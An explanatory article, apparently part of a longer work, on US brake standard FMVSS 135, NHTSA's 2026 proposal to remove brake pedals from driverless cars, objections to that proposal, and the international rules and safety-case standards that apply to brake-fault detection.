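FMVSS 135, short for Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 135, sets the US stopping distances given earlier, 70 metres from 100 km/h with working brakes and 168 metres after a partial failure. Carmakers certify their own cars against it. An interpretation letter from NHTSA counts seven conditions in which the standard requires a brake warning while the car is switched on:

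1. a gross loss of brake fluid or pressure
2. an electrical failure in the anti-lock system or in the system that varies braking between the axles
3. an applied parking brake
4. worn-out pads, if the carmaker has chosen an electrical warning for them
5. in brakes that run on electricity, a failed power source or a battery that is too low
6. in brakes with an electronic control signal, a failed control circuit
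7. in an electric car, a failure of regenerative braking that forms part of the main brakes

To detect the first condition, the carmaker can use a fluid-level switch or check for a pressure difference of 15 bar between the two circuits. With the pressure method, a burst hose lights the lamp the first time the car brakes normally, because the car in the earlier example needs at least 18 bar in the working circuit for a routine stop and has almost none in the burst one. A leak of a few drops a day doesn't produce this difference until air gets into the pipe.

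The list of faults that require a warning does not include brake pads that have lost friction from overheating, a seized caliper, or a booster motor that can build only 40 bar of pressure. A car can have any of these faults, give no warning and still comply.

The standard also does not specify any action after the lamp lights. It limits how much braking a car may lose from a single failure and relies on the driver to see the lamp, slow down and have the car repaired.

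### The 2026 proposal to drop the pedal

NHTSA wrote its brake standard in 1995 for cars with drivers, so the standard requires a foot pedal for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. By 2019, the agency was studying how its rules should treat cars that lack these controls and can drive only at Level 4 or 5 (Federal Register, 2019). On 26 June 2026, it proposed to require manual brake controls only in cars that have manual driving controls.

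In other cars, on-board systems would have to apply the brakes. According to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, this means the car could not rely on a command from outside. A remote operator could still have an extra brake command. The parking brake would no longer have to work by friction, so a mechanical lock in the drivetrain would be allowed. It would still have to hold the car on a 20 per cent slope for five minutes without electrical power to keep it engaged.

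One of NHTSA's reasons for the change is that a passenger who pressed a pedal, by accident or on purpose, could override the ADS. The agency also considers the requirement a needless cost. In NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, spoke of removing "pointless barriers to innovative designs". The agency concludes in its official summary that the change would not reduce safety, because the stopping distances stay the same.

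Keeping those distances may be harder for a car without a pedal. In the failed-booster test, today's cars can rely on the driver's foot, but a car without a pedal would presumably need a second electronic way to build pressure to stop within the same 168 metres. That would improve backup hardware, but the test doesn't show whether the car would have found the fault by itself, because the tester knows which part has failed.

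The stopping distance would also be measured from a different moment. For a car with a brake pedal, measurement begins when a foot applies force to the pedal. Under the proposal, it would begin when the electronic braking command is sent, according to Crowell & Moring's law firm alert *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). At 100 km/h, the measured distance would include the 5.6 metres a car covers if its brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, but not the 14 metres it covers if the driving software takes half a second to decide to brake.

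According to Sidley, NHTSA accepts that the amended standard would not cover whether a car brakes at the right moment, or hard enough, for the traffic around it. The agency is developing separate requirements for how automated cars drive.

### Testing brakes that have no pedal

Test engineers currently use a load cell on the brake pedal to measure how hard a driver pushes. In a car without a pedal, the brake command might be a target deceleration, a torque, or a position for the motor that pushes the master cylinder. According to the trade magazine Automotive Testing Technology International, the industry has not agreed which signal corresponds to a human panic stop, so NHTSA would let each manufacturer specify one. Independent laboratories would need the manufacturer's private list of signals to run the test.

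The choice of signal affects whether the test can detect fading pads. After repeated braking to heat the brakes, the car makes two stops from 100 km/h, and at least one must take no more than 89 metres. Suppose a car just meets the 70-metre limit with cold brakes and then loses a quarter of its pad friction. At the same brake pressure, it needs

70 / 0.75 = 93 metres

and fails. If the command is a target deceleration instead, the controller raises the pressure by a third and the car stops in 70 metres again. It passes, although the pads are just as weak.

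A car that passes this way may deserve to, since the extra pressure benefits passengers too. But the same correction kept the driving software from detecting fading pads in the earlier example. According to the magazine article, the proposal doesn't specify whether testers should switch the correction off. Testers could leave it on and record the pressure during both the cold and the hot stops. The test would then measure both the car's stopping distance and how much of its reserve the controller had used.

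### A warning in every seat

The current standard requires the brake warning to be in the driver's clear view. For a car without manual controls, the proposal would require it to be visible from every seat. NHTSA tentatively concluded that passengers need the information to decide whether and how to use the vehicle. According to Crowell & Moring, the agency also asked whether an app notification might work better.

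Some companies had argued that a brake warning in such a car only needs to reach the ADS. NHTSA "tentatively disagrees", according to a passage of the proposal quoted in The Drive's *Traffic Regulators Vow to Unleash ‘Innovation’ by Eliminating Robotaxi Brake Pedals*. The disagreement is about whether passengers should also be warned. It leaves open whether the software must receive the warning, and neither Sidley nor Crowell & Moring describes any proposed requirement that it does.

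NHTSA seems to assume that the software has some information about the brakes. It would drop the warning for an applied parking brake because the ADS monitors the parking brake as part of normal operation. That assumption is reasonable for a part that the ADS itself applies and releases, but it would be a poor one for fluid loss or a failed control circuit. As the published interfaces described earlier show, the ADS receives information about those faults only if someone has designed a message for them.

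Passengers can do little with the warning during a trip. Someone who sees a red lamp at 100 km/h has no brake pedal to press, and the lamp may not make the car slow down any sooner. Robotaxis also often drive empty between riders, when nobody is there to see the lamp. The lamp would be most useful to someone about to get in, who could refuse the ride.

Requiring cars to send the same seven conditions to the driving software would add little expense, because cars must already detect them to light the lamp. The requirement would not cover other faults, but it would guarantee that a developer who buys a car from another company gets at least the information a human driver gets today.

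### Objections from states and unions

The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA) represents the officials who license drivers and register vehicles in the United States and Canada. In its comment on the proposal, AAMVA (2026) asked NHTSA to keep manual brake controls for passengers and emergency crews, and to postpone the change until the agency had settled how on-board braking and a passenger's stop control would work together. The association agreed that a remote command should not be the only way to brake, and said that anyone who operates a car remotely should hold a suitable licence.

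NHTSA had written that it was not yet taking a position on how a passenger should be able to stop the car. Jalopnik's *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes* reported that a representative, when asked about this, repeated a passage of the proposal. The passage says the agency expects manufacturers to provide some way to stop the car, which would probably vary between manufacturers.

The association's objection is strongest for a car whose electronics have failed. A pedal with a hydraulic link to the wheels would still work in such a car, but a stop button that sends a request to the ADS would not. A button might be enough for gradual brake faults, because a passenger who hears the pads grind or smells them burning could press it to stop the car and then call the operator.

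The Transportation Trades Department (2026), a federation of transport unions within the AFL-CIO, asked NHTSA to withdraw the proposal. It wants enforceable federal standards for automated vehicles before companies deploy them, not changes to old standards that make deployment easier. As evidence, the federation cited NHTSA's own letter to developers of 8 July 2026, which described driverless cars entering emergency scenes and blocking ambulances. It also fears that the change could later help remove drivers from commercial vehicles, though the proposal doesn't cover those directly.

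That letter concerns how the cars perceive and respond to a scene, not their brakes, so it is weak evidence against removing a pedal. It better supports the federation's wider point that no federal standard yet tests how the cars drive. Neither organisation asked NHTSA to require that cars detect more kinds of brake fault or pass brake warnings to the driving software.

NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for comments by 30 days, to 26 August 2026, at the request of the law firm Varnum. The existing rules, including the pedal requirement, continue to apply until a final rule takes effect.

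### Exemptions, recalls and crash reports

A company that wants to sell cars without a brake pedal in the meantime can apply for an exemption. NHTSA can grant one if, for example, the car is at least as safe overall as one that complies. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a new approach in which each exemption comes with an operational authorisation, a set of conditions that the agency can revise as the company expands. The law lets NHTSA set whatever terms it considers appropriate, so it could require evidence that a car detects brake faults.

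The agency can also act on safety defects that no standard covers, as it did when it pressed Pony.ai to file a recall. This power applies to both brake software and driving software. But someone must first discover the defect, often after customers have experienced it on the road, as with Volvo's brake software in 2025.

Developers must also report certain crashes that involve automated driving. NHTSA gets no crash report when a robotaxi detects a brake fault and parks safely, or when a car drives for weeks with a failed backup and never needs it. Crash reports are therefore a poor measure of how often detection works.

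On the day it proposed the brake changes, NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary programme it had proposed in January 2025. Companies that joined would have reported data to the agency and disclosed some of it publicly, in return for possible exemptions. The plan also included independent assessors. According to Crowell & Moring, NHTSA expected few companies to take part. Carmakers had objected to the reporting burden, while the National Safety Council, a safety charity, wanted the programme to be mandatory.

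### The United Nations rules

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a United Nations body, manages vehicle rules under three treaties, one of which covers only periodic inspections. A 1958 treaty covers UN Regulations, which bind the countries that choose to apply them. These include Japan and most of Europe but not the United States. The United States has joined the 1998 treaty, which covers global technical regulations.

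UN Regulation No. 157 took effect in 2021 and covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 feature. It requires the system to check itself continually for failures. It also defines a "severe vehicle failure", one that would affect manual driving too, and gives a brake failure as an example. The sequence after a failure is:

1. The system asks the driver to take over.
2. If the driver doesn't respond within 10 seconds, the car begins to stop by itself.
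3. It normally slows at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

At 100 km/h, a car covers 278 metres in 10 seconds. After a severe failure, the system may therefore begin stopping immediately and exceed the braking limit.

The regulation allows for a severe failure that may leave the system unable to meet all its requirements. The system must then try to hand control safely back to the driver. This works if the driver has a pedal with a hydraulic link to the wheels. In a robotaxi, handing back control would leave nobody in control, so the regulation is a poor model for driverless cars.

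WP.29's draft global regulation on automated driving systems is also meant to cover driverless cars. According to the summary in NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), it would set general requirements for the driving task and rules for how the system interacts with users. Manufacturers would have to maintain a safety management system, submit a safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe), and monitor their vehicles after deployment. The summary lists no requirements specific to brakes.

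In January 2026, NHTSA expected the working party that wrote the draft to consider it in the spring and WP.29 to vote on it later in the year. A favourable vote would not make the regulation US law, because each country that has joined the 1998 treaty would start its own process to adopt all or part of the text. A country could also notify WP.29 that it can't adopt the text.

The United States had not settled its position when it published the notice. NHTSA asked the public whether the requirements were technically feasible, whether they conflicted with US standards and how they might affect innovation. It later extended the comment period, according to the American Public Transportation Association's *Notice and request for comments on a proposed Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

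The Vehicle Safety Act requires federal standards to be objective, which may make it hard to adopt a safety case as one. A safety case is harder to judge objectively than a 70-metre stopping distance, because two reviewers can read the same case and disagree. NHTSA describes its own planned performance standards as the first in the world that could meet the Act's requirement.

An objective test of fault detection seems possible. A laboratory could disable one brake circuit without signalling the fault to the driving software, send the car round a fixed course, and check whether it slows to a speed from which the remaining circuit can stop it within the clear road ahead.

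### The European Union and China

The European Union adopted Regulation 2022/1426 for fully automated vehicles in August 2022. An approval authority must examine a vehicle type before companies can sell it, whereas US carmakers certify their own vehicles. The automated driving system (ADS) must diagnose its own faults and those of the vehicle's other systems, determine whether it can still drive safely, and carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre if it can't. If the fault affects the brakes or steering, the ADS must account for their remaining performance during the manoeuvre.

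That last requirement comes closest to what a planner needs, because a car can't allow for its remaining braking without an estimate of it. But the regulation sets no minimum loss of braking that the car must detect, and no time limit for detecting it. The manufacturer must document how its design deals with faults, and the authority reviews the documents and tests the vehicle. A car whose software missed a 30 per cent loss of pad friction might therefore pass or fail depending on how closely the reviewers looked at friction.

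China marks its mandatory national standards GB and its recommended ones GB/T. Its brake standard for passenger cars, GB 21670, is mandatory, and the government revised it in 2025. Its general requirements for automated driving systems, GB/T 44721 of 2024, are only recommended, but Chinese authorities have been preparing a mandatory safety standard for automated driving.

### Voluntary standards and the safety case

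Developers can also follow standards that no government requires. UL 4600, written mainly by Philip Koopman and first published by the US standards organisation UL in 2020, covers the safety case for autonomous products. ISO/TS 5083, an international technical specification from 2025, covers the design and testing of automated driving systems and replaced the report TR 4804. ISO 26262, which sets targets for random hardware failures, is also voluntary, though carmakers commonly require suppliers to follow it in their contracts.

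A safety case for brake-fault detection might claim that the car never overestimates its braking ability by more than 25 per cent. The developer would then have to support that claim step by step.

1. The planner adds a quarter to every stopping distance, which covers an undetected loss of up to 20 per cent.
2. A monitor that compares brake pressure with deceleration detects any larger loss of friction, and 299 injected faults without a miss support a detection rate of 99 per cent.
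3. The brake controller detects a burst hose within a tenth of a second of the next braking request.

A careful reviewer would notice that none of these steps covers a booster motor limited to 40 bar, because routine stops never need that much pressure. The developer would have to add a hard stop in the depot every morning or withdraw the claim. Checking the car against the seven warning conditions in the US standard would not reveal this gap, because a car with such a motor complies with them.

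A safety case depends on who reviews it, because a developer whose own staff write and check it could overlook the same fault twice. UL 4600 therefore calls for independent assessment, but a company that adopts the standard voluntarily can choose how much of the result to publish. If countries adopt the draft global regulation with its safety-case requirement, a regulator would receive the safety case and could ask what happens when the brakes are weak and nothing reports it.
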